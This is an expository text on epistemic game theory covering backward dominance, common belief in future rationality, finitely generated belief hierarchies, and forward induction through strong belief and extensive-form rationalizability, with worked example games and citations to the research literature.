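| **Ann: *E*** | −1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |

Ann has four strategies: Out, In-*U*, In-*D* and In-*E*. There are two lists, one for the start, where only Ann chooses, and one without Out for the information sets after In, where both players choose.

In round 1, Ann compares her strategies at the start. In-*D* gives her at most 2 and In-*E* at most 1, so Out strictly dominates both. In-*U* stays because it gives her 4 if Bob chooses *L*. Nothing comes before the start, so these comparisons remove strategies only from the first list.

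After In, Ann can no longer choose Out. Of the three strategies still available to her, In-*D* gives her 1 more than In-*E* in every column, so we eliminate In-*E*. We keep both In-*D* and In-*U* because In-*D* is better against *R* and *X* but worse against *L*. We eliminate none of Bob's strategies in this round, since *L* is his best response to *U*, *R* to *D*, and *X* to *E*.

In round 2, the second list contains only In-*U* and In-*D* for Ann. *X* gives Bob 0.5 against either. An even mix of *L* and *R* gives him an average of 1 against *U* and 2 against *D*, so it strictly dominates *X*. The procedure removes *X* after In, and also at the start because the start comes earlier.

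Nothing changes in round 3. Each of Ann's strategies after In is a best response to one of Bob's remaining columns, and each of those columns is a best response to one of her strategies. At the start, In-*U* is best if Ann gives *L* a probability of at least three quarters, and Out is best if she gives it less.

| | List for the start | List after In |
|---|---|---|
| **Before round 1** | Out, In-*U*, In-*D*, In-*E*; *L*, *R*, *X* | In-*U*, In-*D*, In-*E*; *L*, *R*, *X* |
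| **After round 1** | Out, In-*U*; *L*, *R*, *X* | In-*U*, In-*D*; *L*, *R*, *X* |
| **After round 2** | Out, In-*U*; *L*, *R* | In-*U*, In-*D*; *L*, *R* |

So Ann can rationally choose Out or In-*U* under common belief in future rationality, and Bob can rationally choose *L* or *R*.

In-*D* survives after In even though round 1 removed it at the start. At the start, Ann does better with Out, which gives her 3. Once she has chosen In, Out is no longer available, and *D* is better than *U* if she gives *L* a probability below one third. Someone with that belief should have chosen Out, so if Bob expects *D*, he has to think that Ann made a mistake by choosing In but will choose rationally from now on. Common belief in future rationality allows this because the mistake is in the past.

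He doesn't have to think so, though. He can also believe that Ann went in on purpose because she expected *L*, and that she will choose *U*. Bob's best choice is *L* if he gives *U* a probability of at least two thirds, and *R* if he gives it less. *R* therefore survives only because In-*D* does. (Forward induction, which treats Ann's move as rational if it can, removes In-*D* here and leads to a different prediction.)

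The separate lists make a difference even in this small game. Suppose we treated it as a one-shot game in which Ann picks one of her four strategies, Bob picks a column, and his column has no effect if she picks Out. Iterated elimination would again remove In-*D* and In-*E*, but then stop without removing *X*. If Bob is certain that Ann will pick Out, he is indifferent between all three columns, so nothing strictly dominates *X*. The backward dominance procedure removes *X* because it compares Bob's columns on the assumption that he has to choose.

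The procedure takes three rounds in the house-painting game. Round 1 removes the price of 500 for both players at the stage where Barbara has rejected the other job. At the start of the game, it leaves her only two strategies, which are to accept the other job or to reject it and ask for 400. Once her rival can no longer ask for 500, rejecting the job and asking for 400 earns her at most 200, so round 2 removes that strategy at the start of the game. Round 2 also removes the price of 400 for both players after a rejection, and round 3 removes 300. Barbara therefore accepts the other job, and if she were to reject it, her rival would ask for 200.

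### Backward induction

A game has perfect information if the players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction, which finds the best choice at each of the last decision points, then works back through the earlier ones, taking the later choices as given. This gives a unique answer if there are no ties, meaning that no player ever has two choices that lead to outcomes she likes equally well.

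In these games, the backward dominance procedure gives the same answer. If the game ends after an information set, the player who chooses there has one best choice. Any strategy that leads there and makes a different choice is strictly dominated, so round 1 removes it from the list for that information set and from the lists for all earlier ones.

Some information sets are followed only by such final choices. After round 1, every strategy on the list at such an information set makes the best final choices, so each option there leads to one definite outcome. There are no ties, so one option is best, and round 2 removes the strategies that choose another. Each further round settles the choices one step earlier. If no path through the game has more than *m* choices, then after *m* rounds, each player's only strategy left at the start is the one that backward induction selects.

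Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, use a small centipede game, in which players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue. If Ann stops at the start, she gets 2 and Bob gets 0. If she continues, Bob can stop, which gives her 1 and him 3. If he continues, Ann can either stop, which gives her 4 and him 2, or continue, which gives her 3 and him 5.

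Round 1 removes Ann's plan to go in and continue at the end, because stopping gives her 4 instead of 3. Round 2 removes Bob's option to continue, because he now expects 2 from continuing and gets 3 from stopping. Round 3 removes Ann's plan to go in and stop at the end, because she now expects 1 from going in and gets 2 from staying out. But it removes this plan only from the list for the start of the game. The plan stays on Bob's list, so if Ann unexpectedly goes in, he will expect her to stop at the end.

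The backward induction paradox is an objection to this expectation. If Ann goes in, she has departed from backward induction once, and Bob might reasonably suspect that she will do so again. He does at least as well by continuing if he thinks there is at least a one-third chance that she will continue at the end. Ann does at least as well by going in if she thinks there is at least a one-third chance that Bob will continue, so her departure may have been sensible.

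Asheim and Brunnschweiler point out that this argument fails if every player moves only once, because Bob may learn nothing about one player from another's surprising move. They want a theory that predicts backward induction in such games, but not in every game where somebody moves twice. Common belief in future rationality leads to backward induction in both kinds of game.

The objection does not show that common belief in future rationality is inconsistent, since Bob can treat each surprise as an isolated slip. But rationality alone doesn't require this, so his confidence in his opponent's future rationality is an additional assumption. It becomes harder to accept in a long game where the same opponent has surprised him several times.

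### The order of unseen moves

Perea uses three versions of one game to show that, under common belief in future rationality, it matters whether the players move simultaneously or one after the other with the first move hidden. The following payoffs reproduce the pattern he describes.

| | Bob: *l* | Bob: *r* |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: *a*** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: *b*** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Ann: *c*** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

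For Ann, *b* strictly dominates *c*. Bob would choose *r* only if he thought that *c* was fairly likely.

If Ann and Bob move simultaneously, the procedure removes *c*, then *r*, then *b*, which leaves *a* and *l*. If Ann moves first and Bob doesn't see her choice, her move is already in the past when he chooses, so he may believe that she mistakenly chose *c*. He can then choose either column, and Ann can choose *a* or *b*. If Bob moves first and Ann doesn't see his choice, he must believe that she won't choose *c*, so he chooses *l*. But she may believe that he mistakenly chose *r*, so she can choose *a* or *b*.

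It is odd that the prediction changes even though nobody learns anything new. The assumption seems most natural when a surprise forces a player to explain a past move. In this game, a player can believe without any evidence that a past move was irrational.

### Bayesian updating

A player who follows Bayesian updating changes her beliefs only as far as her observations require. If she reaches an information set she thought possible, she drops the strategies she can now rule out and scales up the probabilities of the others so that they again add to 1. If she reaches an information set to which she gave probability zero, the rule doesn't apply, and she needs a new belief.

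Perea (2014) proves that the backward dominance procedure selects exactly the strategies that players can rationally choose under common belief in future rationality, provided that neither Bayesian updating nor common belief in it is required.

A small change to the last example shows how this proviso can matter. Suppose Bob first decides whether to play and gets 0 if he refuses. If he agrees, Ann chooses *a*, *b* or *c*, and then Bob chooses *l* or *r* without seeing her choice. Bob now has an information set before Ann's move, and there he must believe that she won't choose *c*. So at the start, the procedure removes his plan to agree and then choose *r*.

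When he chooses his column, however, Ann has already moved, and *c* is still on the list for that information set. Without Bayesian updating, he may now believe that she chose *c*, although he has seen nothing new since ruling it out. Ann may therefore expect *r* and choose *b*.

With Bayesian updating, Bob would still be certain that Ann hadn't chosen *c*, so he would choose *l*. If Ann believed he reasoned this way, she would choose *a*. The procedure leaves her both *a* and *b*, but adding common belief in Bayesian updating to common belief in future rationality leaves her only *a*.

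### Related procedures

Antonio Penta proposed a closely related procedure, backwards rationalizability. His original version removes both beliefs and strategies, while backward dominance removes only strategies. Catonini and Penta (2024), in *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction*, define backwards rationalizability for games in which players see all earlier moves but may not know one another's payoffs. In each round, a strategy survives if it is optimal throughout the game under beliefs that follow Bayesian updating. At each point in the game, these beliefs may include only plans for the rest of the game that belong to strategies that survived the previous round. The opponent's earlier moves need not fit any of these strategies, so a player can again treat them as mistakes.

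Catonini and Penta prove that one can solve such a game by working back from the end and applying ordinary one-shot elimination to each remaining part of it. In the Out/In game, we start with the second stage on its own, where elimination removes *E* and then *X*, leaving *U*, *D*, *L* and *R*. We then add the choice between Out and In, and Out eliminates In-*D*. This leaves Out, In-*U*, *L* and *R*, the same strategies as before.

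In-*D* also survives after In for another reason. Catonini and Penta show that, from any point in a game, backwards rationalizability makes the same predictions for the rest of the game as it would if the game began there. If the second stage were the whole game, Bob would have no reason to rule out *D*, and under this kind of reasoning he still has none after Ann gives up 3 to get there.

Solving from the end can leave slightly more strategies than backwards rationalizability does, but the extra ones differ from the rest only in what a player would do after departing from her own plan. The definition of a strategy used here omits those choices anyway.

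Jing Chen and Silvio Micali independently developed a backward robust solution, which is equivalent to the backward dominance procedure.

Bonanno (2014), in *A doxastic behavioral characterization of generalized backward induction*, does not use strategies, because he objects that they build in claims about what players would do in situations that never arise. In his models, players have beliefs only when they actually choose, and the procedure removes individual choices rather than complete plans. It starts at the information sets followed only by final outcomes, removes strictly dominated choices there, and works back to the start of the game. This yields a set of possible ways for the game to go, and Bonanno proves that these are exactly the ones that can occur when players choose rationally, believe that later players will do so, believe that later players will believe the same, and so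 on.

Bonanno considers this idea essentially the same as Perea's, but judging each choice separately can allow more combinations of choices. In the Out/In game, Ann may go in because she expects to choose *U* and get 4. If she comes to expect *R* before her second choice, she may choose *D* instead. Each choice is rational given her belief at the time, although In-*D* was never a rational plan.

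His basic version also uses only the ranking of outcomes, without probabilities. It therefore can't remove *X* after In, since neither *L* nor *R* alone is better than *X* against both *U* and *D*. The even mix that eliminated *X* requires payoffs that represent preferences over gambles, and Bonanno notes that his analysis can be extended to include such payoffs.

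## Building and checking an infinite belief hierarchy in finitely many steps

The backward dominance procedure finds the strategies that Ann can choose under common belief in future rationality, but it doesn't specify her beliefs. To hold this common belief, she needs a belief hierarchy that meets a separate condition for every *k*, and some critics conclude that nobody could have such a hierarchy.

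### The objection

The argument applies to common belief in rationality and to common belief in future rationality alike:

1. Common belief consists of infinitely many conditions, one for each *k*.
2. A real reasoner can check only finitely many conditions.
3. So no real reasoner can have common belief.

Jean-Pierre Dupuy describes the same worry as the main criticism of common knowledge, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The critics say that the mind is a finite machine but would have to carry out an actually infinite number of tests.

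The first premise is true, and no finite set of the conditions implies the rest. For example, Ann could meet the first hundred conditions but not the next one.

The second premise is plausible if Ann has to check the conditions one at a time. But the conclusion is about meeting the conditions, not checking them, so the argument must also assume that Ann can meet them only by checking each one separately. Perea (2015), in *Finite Reasoning Procedures for Dynamic Games*, shows that this assumption is false for finite games. Ann can check all the conditions together if her hierarchy is finitely generated, and she can construct such a hierarchy in finitely many steps. Similarly, one can verify that the digit 9 never appears in the decimal expansion of 1/7, because the same six digits keep repeating.

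### Checking a hierarchy

Suppose we have a finite table of types and want to know whether one of Ann's types, *t*, has common belief in future rationality. We first collect every type that plays a part in her hierarchy. Start with *t* alone, add the types of Bob's that *t* considers possible at any of her information sets, then add the types of Ann's that those types consider possible, and so on:

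$$R_1=\{t\},\qquad R_{m+1}=R_m\cup\{\text{types that some type in } R_m \text{ considers possible}\}.$$

We stop when a pass adds no new type. If the table has *n* types, at most *n* − 1 passes can add one. Perea calls the collected types the relevant types for *t*.

We then test whether each relevant type believes in the other player's future rationality. For each strategy-type pair that the type considers possible at an information set, we check that the strategy is optimal, from that point on, for the type paired with it. This takes finitely many comparisons of expected utility.

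Ann's type *t* has common belief in future rationality exactly when every relevant type passes. If *t* has common belief, then *t* passes because of 1-fold belief, the types it considers possible pass because of 2-fold belief, the types those consider possible pass because of 3-fold belief, and so on for all the relevant types.

Suppose every relevant type passes, so that they all have 1-fold belief. Relevant types consider only relevant types possible, so if they all have (*k* − 1)-fold belief, each is certain that the other player has it too, which is *k*-fold belief. By induction, they all have *k*-fold belief for every *k*.

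Logicians' definition of common belief suits this kind of search. Pacuit (2015) explains in *Dynamic Models of Rational Deliberation in Games* that players have common belief in a statement if it is true at the end of every finite path from the actual situation, where each step leads to a situation that one of the players considers possible. There may be infinitely many paths, but in a finite model they can reach only finitely many situations.

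### Constructing the types

Ann can use the check only if she already has a hierarchy. To build one, she first runs the backward dominance procedure until it stops. For each information set, she then creates one type for each strategy left on its list. The type $t_A^{s,h}$ supports Ann's strategy $s$ from information set $h$ onwards, and $t_B^{r,h}$ does the same for Bob's strategy $r$.

Since $s$ is still on the list for $h$, nothing strictly dominates it at any of Ann's information sets from $h$ onwards. By Pearce's lemma, at each such information set $h'$ that $s$ can reach, there is a belief $\mu_{h'}$ about Bob's remaining strategies that makes $s$ optimal. At Ann's other information sets, any belief about the strategies that Bob has left there will do. The type's full belief at $h'$ is then

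$$b_A(t_A^{s,h},h')(r,t_B)=\begin{cases}\mu_{h'}(r) & \text{if } t_B=t_B^{r,h'},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Whenever Ann considers one of Bob's strategies possible at $h'$, she pairs it with the type that supports it from $h'$ onwards, so she is certain that Bob will choose rationally from then on. Bob's types are built the same way, so every type in the table believes in the other player's future rationality. By the result about relevant types, every type also has common belief in future rationality.

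In the Out/In game, backward dominance leaves Out, In-*U*, *L* and *R* on the list for the start, and In-*U*, In-*D*, *L* and *R* on the list after In. This makes eight types, and each can be certain of a single strategy.

| Type created for | Belief at the start | Belief after In |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Out, at the start** | *R* | *R* |
| **Ann: In-*U*, at the start** | *L* | *L* |
| **Ann: In-*U*, after In** | *L* | *L* |
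| **Ann: In-*D*, after In** | *R* | *R* |
| **Bob: *L*, at the start** | none | In-*U* |
| **Bob: *L*, after In** | none | In-*U* |
| **Bob: *R*, at the start** | none | In-*D* |
| **Bob: *R*, after In** | none | In-*D* |

Bob has no belief at the start because he doesn't choose there. The table leaves out the partner types, but they follow from the recipe. For example, at the start, Ann's type for Out pairs *R* with Bob's type for *R* at the start. After In, it pairs *R* with his type for *R* after In.

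Several of these types are duplicates, with the same belief hierarchy under different names. *When Do Types Induce the Same Belief Hierarchy?* (2016) gives a method for finding duplicates without writing out any hierarchies. It starts with all of a player's types in one group. Each pass splits a group if its members give different probabilities to some combination of a strategy and a group of the other player's types. After *n* passes, two types are in the same group exactly when their beliefs agree up to order *n*. The paper works with one belief per type, but describes the method as likely to extend to games played over time.

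In the Out/In game, the first pass separates Ann's types that expect *L* from those that expect *R*, and Bob's types that expect In-*U* from those that expect In-*D*. The second pass splits none of these groups, so four types are enough.

| Type | Belief at each information set | Rational strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann, $a_L$** | certain: Bob chooses *L* and is $b_L$ | In-*U* |
| **Ann, $a_R$** | certain: Bob chooses *R* and is $b_R$ | Out |
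| **Bob, $b_L$** | certain: Ann chooses In-*U* and is $a_L$ | *L* |
| **Bob, $b_R$** | certain: Ann chooses In-*D* and is $a_R$ | *R* |

This table supports all four strategies that survive at the start. We can also use it to try out the check on $a_R$, for which the only relevant types are $a_R$ and $b_R$. Ann's type passes because *R* is Bob's best choice against *D*. Bob's type passes because *D* gives Ann 2 against *R*, while *U* would give her 0 and *E* 1. Going in was a mistake for her, but that doesn't matter because it is in the past. These two tests verify *k*-fold belief for every *k*.

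We now add two types. Bob's type $b_X$ is certain that Ann chooses In-*E* and has type $a_R$. Ann's type $a_X$ is certain that Bob chooses *X* and has type $b_X$. Type $a_X$ passes the check, because *X* is Bob's best choice against *E*. But $b_X$ is also relevant for $a_X$, and it fails, because *E* is not the best choice for $a_R$ after In. So $a_X$ has 1-fold but not 2-fold belief in future rationality. The rational strategy for $a_X$ is Out, as it is for $a_R$, so a hierarchy that fails the check may still lead to a strategy supported by one that passes.

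### Which hierarchies and games this covers

Perea proves that the constructed table contains a suitable type for every strategy that survives at the start. No hierarchy with common belief in future rationality, even one that would need infinitely many types, supports a strategy that doesn't survive. Finitely generated hierarchies therefore support every strategy that this common belief allows.

Some other hierarchies meet the conditions. In the Out/In game, Ann may be certain that Bob chooses *L* and that he gives *U* a probability of 3/4. She may also think he believes that, if she chooses *U*, she is certain that he chooses *L* and gives *U* a probability of 4/5. The probabilities continue with 5/6, 6/7 and so on without end. Suppose Bob always pairs *D* with $a_R$. Every choice in this hierarchy is then rational from the relevant point on, because *L* is best for Bob whenever he gives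 *U* a probability of at least two thirds. No finite table can produce the hierarchy, since it contains infinitely many different first-order beliefs. But the much simpler $a_L$ leads Ann to the same choice, In-*U*.

The theorem is limited to finite games. Machina's game, where the lower of two positive integers wins, is a counterexample among infinite ones.

A finite procedure can also be far too long to carry out. Suppose Ann chooses one of 20 moves, and Bob sees her move and then chooses between two options. Bob has 2²⁰ strategies, more than a million, although the game has only 40 possible endings. The theorem guarantees that the procedure ends, but not that it does so within a practical amount of time or memory.

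A table of types gives Ann beliefs of every order if she counts as believing whatever her other beliefs settle and she could work out. Most people would accept this for numbers. They would say that Ann believes 1,000,003 is larger than 12, even if she has never compared the two. A critic could still insist that a belief counts only once somebody has explicitly thought it. By that very demanding standard, being able to derive a millionth-order belief from the table doesn't mean Ann has it, and no finite reasoner has common belief in anything.

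### Reasoning procedures and analysts' tools

A game theorist can use backward dominance to calculate which strategies are possible without claiming that any player does the same. Perea proposes that a player could also use it to find her strategies and the beliefs that support them. By contrast, he sees no clear reasoning procedure that a player could follow for Nash equilibrium. He also observes that epistemic game theory has mostly developed standards for judging a hierarchy that a player already has, and he considers explaining how players arrive at one a major challenge for the field.

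His construction only partly answers this question. It gives Ann both $a_L$ and $a_R$ in the Out/In game, but no reason to adopt one over the other. Pacuit surveys models that describe deliberation as a sequence of changes in belief, and some of these models do lead to a particular choice.

In a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, each player begins with a probability of ending up with each of her own strategies, and both players know all these probabilities. They calculate the expected utility of every strategy and move towards the ones that do better than their current mixture. One rule for doing this is

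$$p'(s)=\frac{k\,p(s)+c(s)}{k+\sum_{s'} c(s')},$$

where $c(s)$ is the amount by which strategy $s$ does better than the mixture, or zero if it does no better. A larger $k$ (unrelated to the *k* in *k*-fold belief) makes the changes more gradual.

Pacuit applies this to a game in which (*u*, *l*) gives Ann 2 and Bob 1, (*d*, *r*) gives Ann 1 and Bob 2, and the other combinations give both 0. Ann starts with a probability of 0.2 for *u*, and Bob starts with 0.9 for *l*. If they acted on these probabilities immediately, Ann would choose *u*, Bob would choose *r*, and both would get nothing. Instead, the first step raises Ann's probability of *u* to about 0.22 and Bob's probability of *r* to about 0.12. (Pacuit says he sets *k* to 1, but his results match a *k* of 50.) In his simulation, repeated steps lead them to (*u*, *l*).

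Skyrms's model gives a definite answer here because it starts with more information than backward dominance, which needs only the description of the game. The model's answer can depend on the initial probabilities and the rule for changing them, and the players must know each other's probabilities throughout.

Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden propose a procedure that leaves more undecided. At each stage, a player accepts strategies that are optimal under every belief still allowed, rejects those that are optimal under none, and does neither with the rest. Every allowed belief must then give accepted strategies positive probability and rejected ones zero. In one of Pacuit's examples, Bob accepts both of his strategies, so he can pick either. Ann rejects two of her four strategies but can't decide between the other two, because she can't tell which strategy Bob will pick.

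Johan van Benthem's approach is closer to iterated elimination. The players start by considering every outcome of a one-shot game possible. They then assume that nobody chooses a strategy that is strictly dominated among the remaining outcomes, drop the outcomes that conflict with this, and repeat. Van Benthem proved that exactly the outcomes that survive iterated elimination remain at the end.

This result shows how elimination could be a process of changing one's mind, but it is not evidence that anyone changes their mind this way. Pacuit says that none of the models he surveys is meant to describe the players' practical reasoning. Perea's theorem likewise shows that a player could reason her way to common belief in future rationality, but not whether people or machines do.

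Experiments suggest that people can judge deeply nested beliefs without working through each order. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, gave participants stories in which two characters learn of an event, such as a car crash. When the characters witnessed the event in each other's presence, participants were on average 87.7% certain that a character knew of it, and 72.5% certain of a belief with six layers of nesting. In this case, 63.3% considered beliefs of arbitrary depth justified, compared with 23.3% when one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge.

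De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people combine a limited ability to track nested beliefs with a sense that some events are public. They also describe a finite way to represent common knowledge, using a statement that refers to itself: both people know about the event, and both know this statement. A table of types does the same with rows that refer to one another. But the experiments concern knowledge of an event that both characters can see. Ann and Bob see no such event to reveal their rationality, so they need some other reason to believe in it.

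## Reading past moves as rational, and what finitely many steps of it imply

In the Out/In game, backward dominance allows Bob to treat Ann's decision to go in as a mistake, so he can expect *D* and choose *R*. But Ann gave up a guaranteed 3 to go in, and *U* is the only choice that could earn her more. If Bob thinks she went in on purpose, he should expect *U* and choose *L*. If Ann expects him to reason this way, she should go in and get 4.

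Bob's argument is an example of forward induction, which uses a player's past moves to work out what she believes and what she will do next. Guarino (2023), in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*, credits the idea to Elon Kohlberg, who presented it at a conference in 1981. Many later authors used it to choose between equilibria. Pearce instead built it into an elimination procedure, and later work identified the beliefs that justify that procedure.

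### Strong belief in rationality

Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational if he is certain of it at the start of the game and remains certain as long as the moves he has seen her make are consistent with it. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, use strong belief to describe forward induction in terms of players' beliefs. In their approach, players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and each player has a belief at the start even if someone else moves first.

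Formally, let $F$ be a set of strategy-type pairs for Ann. Bob's type $t_B$ strongly believes $F$ if, at the start and at each of his information sets $h$,

$$F\cap\big(S_A(h)\times T_A\big)\neq\emptyset \quad\text{implies}\quad b_B(t_B,h)(F)=1.$$

If no pair in $F$ could have led to $h$, the condition asks nothing of Bob's belief there.

We can now count steps of reasoning. A player who is rational has taken one step. She has taken two if she also strongly believes that the other player has taken one, three if she also strongly believes that he has taken two, and so on. If $R_A^m$ contains Ann's strategy-type pairs with at least $m$ steps, then

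$$R_A^{m+1}=\{(s,t)\in R_A^m : t \text{ strongly believes } R_B^m\}.$$

A player who has taken *m* steps for every *m* is rational and has common strong belief in rationality. The requirements are cumulative, so Bob must always believe that Ann has taken as many steps as her moves allow. If her move rules out two steps but not one, he must still believe that she has taken one.

### The elimination procedure

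Pearce's procedure is called extensive-form rationalizability. In each round, a strategy survives if it is optimal at every information set it can reach, given the player's beliefs there. At each information set, the player considers only the opponent's strategies that could have led there and, among those, only the ones that have survived the most rounds so far.

*Iterated conditional dominance*, a procedure by Makoto Shimoji and Joel Watson, gives the same result and is easier to compare with backward dominance. Like backward dominance, it keeps a list of strategies for each information set. But when a strategy is strictly dominated at one information set, the procedure removes it from every list, including those for later information sets. If this removes all of a player's strategies from a list, the procedure makes no further changes to that list.

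In the Out/In game, the procedure takes three rounds.

| Round | Strategies removed from every list | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In-*D*, In-*E* | They give Ann at most 2, and Out gives her 3 |
| 2 | *R*, *X* | Against *U*, Bob gets 2 from *L*, 0 from *R* and 0.5 from *X* |
| 3 | Out | Against *L*, Ann gets 4 from In-*U* |

Only In-*U* and *L* remain, whereas backward dominance also leaves Out and *R*.

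In the house-painting game, Barbara can take another job that pays 350 euros. If she rejects it, her rival can see this as rational only by assuming that she thinks he may ask for 500, an irrational price. Strong belief requires him to assume this, so he expects her to ask for 400 and asks for 300 to undercut her. Under common belief in future rationality, he would ask for 200. Barbara accepts the other job in both cases, because she is certain that he won't ask for 500.

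Suppose the other job pays 450 euros instead. No belief can justify rejecting it, so if Barbara rejects it anyway, strong belief no longer restricts what her rival expects. He can ask for 200, 300 or 400. Backward dominance still leaves only 200, because he must expect her to choose her price rationally even if rejecting the job was irrational. Strong belief can therefore lead to either a more precise or a less precise prediction than belief in future rationality.

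The order of elimination also matters here, as Perea shows with a similar game in *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning*. With the original job at 350 euros, if we postpone the removals that depend on comparing a rejection with the other job, elimination after a rejection removes 500, 400 and 300 in turn, and the rival asks for 200. If we remove everything we can in each round, he asks for 300. Perea explains that the rounds rank strategies from least to most rational, and that players use this ranking to interpret surprises. If they eliminated strategies in different orders, they could disagree about which explanation is best.

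### A plan or a mistake?

*Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games* (Battigalli and De Vito, 2021) makes the disagreement more precise by separating what players plan from what they do. A player's plan consists of her beliefs about her own behaviour, and a rational player plans optimally and carries out her plan. If Bob expected Out and sees In, he has to give up either his belief that Ann planned Out or his belief that she carried out her plan.

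Under forward induction, Bob gives up his belief about Ann's plan. If he instead treats her move as a mistake, he keeps that belief and assumes that she slipped once but will follow her plan from now on. Battigalli and De Vito prove that common strong belief in rationality leads to extensive-form rationalizability if the model includes every possible belief hierarchy. Players use strategies that survive backwards rationalizability, a procedure by Penta related to backward dominance, if they always believe that the others plan optimally and will carry out their plans from now on, always believe that the others believe this, and so on.

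In the Out/In game, there is a good case for reading Ann's move as planned. She gave up 3, and to explain this we need only suppose that she expected *L*, a sensible choice for Bob, so assuming a slip seems unnecessary. Forward induction also avoids an oddity of belief in future rationality, since its predictions don't depend on the order of moves that the players can't see. In the game with three such versions, it removes Ann's strictly dominated *c* from each, so the prediction is always *a* and *l*.

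The case is weaker in the house-painting game, because Barbara's rival can see her rejection as planned only if he believes she expected him to name a foolish price. He may find it easier to believe that she slipped. In general, after such a surprise, a player who has common strong belief in rationality must believe that the other player does not have it. Under common belief in future rationality, players can always believe that the others reason as they do.

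This difference affects how large a model the analyst needs. To tell whether a move could be rational, Bob must consider every belief that might have led Ann to make it, including beliefs that don't meet the condition. The standard definition therefore uses a model with every possible belief hierarchy, which is infinite. In some games, a small table can include all the types that matter. Battigalli and De Vito use three types for Ann and two for Bob in one example.

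Becerril-Borja and Perea (2020), in *Common belief in future and restricted past rationality*, propose an intermediate condition under which players always believe that their opponents will choose rationally in the future and, in a restricted sense, have chosen rationally in the past. This condition has its own elimination procedure based on strict dominance, and it allows every strategy that is properly rationalizable when the players choose complete strategies at the outset. Under proper rationalizability, players rule nothing out but consider worse mistakes infinitely less likely than milder ones.

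Out and *R* therefore remain possible in the Out/In game. If Ann expects *R*, Out is her best strategy. In-*D* gives her 1 less than Out, In-*E* 2 less and In-*U* 3 less. If Bob sees In, he can conclude that she made the smallest of these mistakes, expect *D* and choose *R*.

### Same outcome, different strategies

Backward dominance and extensive-form rationalizability lead to the same outcome in every finite game with perfect information and no ties. Backward dominance selects the backward induction strategies in these games. Battigalli proved in 1997 that extensive-form rationalizability leads to the backward induction outcome, but players' plans for situations that never arise may differ from those strategies.

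The following payoffs follow the pattern of an example from Battigalli and De Vito. The players take turns, and the game ends when one of them stops or when Bob continues at his second turn.

| How the game ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at her first turn | 3 | 0 |
| Bob stops at his first turn | 1 | 2 |
| Ann stops at her second turn | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at his second turn | 0 | 4 |
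| Nobody stops | 5 | 3 |

By backward induction, each player stops at every turn. Ann therefore stops immediately, and Bob would stop if she didn't.

With forward induction, Bob looks for a rational reason for Ann to continue. She can get more than 3 only if nobody stops, so she must be planning to continue again in the hope that he always continues. Bob therefore plans to continue once and then stop, which would give him 4 instead of 2. Battigalli and De Vito call the Ann he imagines a "simpleton", because she expects him to make an irrational final move. The real Ann doesn't expect that move, and stops immediately.

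In games without perfect information, such as the Out/In game, the outcomes can differ as well. In *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning*, Perea conjectured that every outcome of extensive-form rationalizability is also possible under common belief in future rationality, but he had no proof.

### When context limits what players can believe

When Ann makes a surprising move, a belief that would explain it may be one that Bob would never attribute to her, perhaps because he knows her history or because they share a social norm that rules the belief out. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, worked out which strategies are possible under common strong belief in rationality when context can restrict beliefs in any way. Brandenburger, Danieli and Friedenberg (2021), in *The implications of finite-order reasoning*, extended the analysis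 to players who take only *m* steps of this reasoning.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi showed that if every belief hierarchy is possible, *m* steps allow exactly the strategies that survive *m* rounds of extensive-form rationalizability. This suggests that if Ann chooses Out, which the third round eliminates, she can't have taken three steps.

Brandenburger and colleagues show that this inference is wrong. They use the Out/In game without *E* and *X*, and suppose that everyone takes for granted that "Bob is tough" and that he goes for his best outcome. Ann is certain of *R* both at the start and after In, Bob is always certain that she believes this, and so on. The players' beliefs are otherwise unrestricted.

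If Ann is rational, she now chooses Out, because In is not rational for her under any beliefs this context allows. If Bob sees In anyway, strong belief in her rationality no longer restricts what he believes, so he can expect *D* and choose *R*. *R* is therefore a rational strategy for Bob that is consistent with strong belief in Ann's rationality. The same reasoning applies at every further step, so Out and *R* are compatible with any number of steps, even though elimination removes *R* in the second round and Out in the third.

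This is possible because strong belief is non-monotonic. Ordinary belief is monotonic: if Bob is certain of a claim, he must also be certain of any weaker claim that follows from it. Suppose Bob starts out certain that Ann will choose Out, but would expect *D* if she went in. He strongly believes "Ann chooses Out", because In contradicts this claim and he doesn't have to keep believing it after seeing In. But he doesn't strongly believe the weaker claim "Ann chooses Out or In-*U*". In is compatible with that claim, so to strongly believe it he would have to expect *U* after In.

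In the tough-Bob context, Ann's only rational strategy is Out, so strong belief in her rationality amounts to the first claim about her choice. If all beliefs are possible, In-*U* can also be rational, so strong belief in her rationality amounts to the second claim. The context rules out some of Ann's beliefs and thereby allows Bob more beliefs. This can't happen in one-shot games, where a context can never make possible a strategy that iterated elimination rules out.

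### Best response sequences

To find what *m* steps allow across all contexts, Brandenburger and colleagues define an *m*-best response sequence. It starts with $Q^0$, the set of all strategy combinations, and continues with sets $Q^1,\dots,Q^m$, each contained in the one before. Each $Q^n$ consists of a set of strategies for each player, and $Q^1$ must not be empty. For every strategy $s$ that a player has in $Q^{n+1}$, there must be a system of beliefs, one for the start and each of the player's information sets, that follows Bayesian updating and meets three conditions:

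1. Under these beliefs, $s$ is optimal at each of the player's information sets that it can reach.
2. The player strongly believes that the opponent's strategy is in $Q^0$, in $Q^1$, and so on up to $Q^n$.
3. Any other strategy of the player's that is optimal under the same beliefs is also in $Q^{n+1}$.

Extensive-form rationalizability produces one such sequence by keeping as many strategies as possible in each round. Other sequences can leave out strategies that a rational player could choose, because the context may rule out the beliefs that would lead to those strategies. In the tough-Bob example, every set after $Q^0$ contains Out for Ann and both *L* and *R* for Bob.

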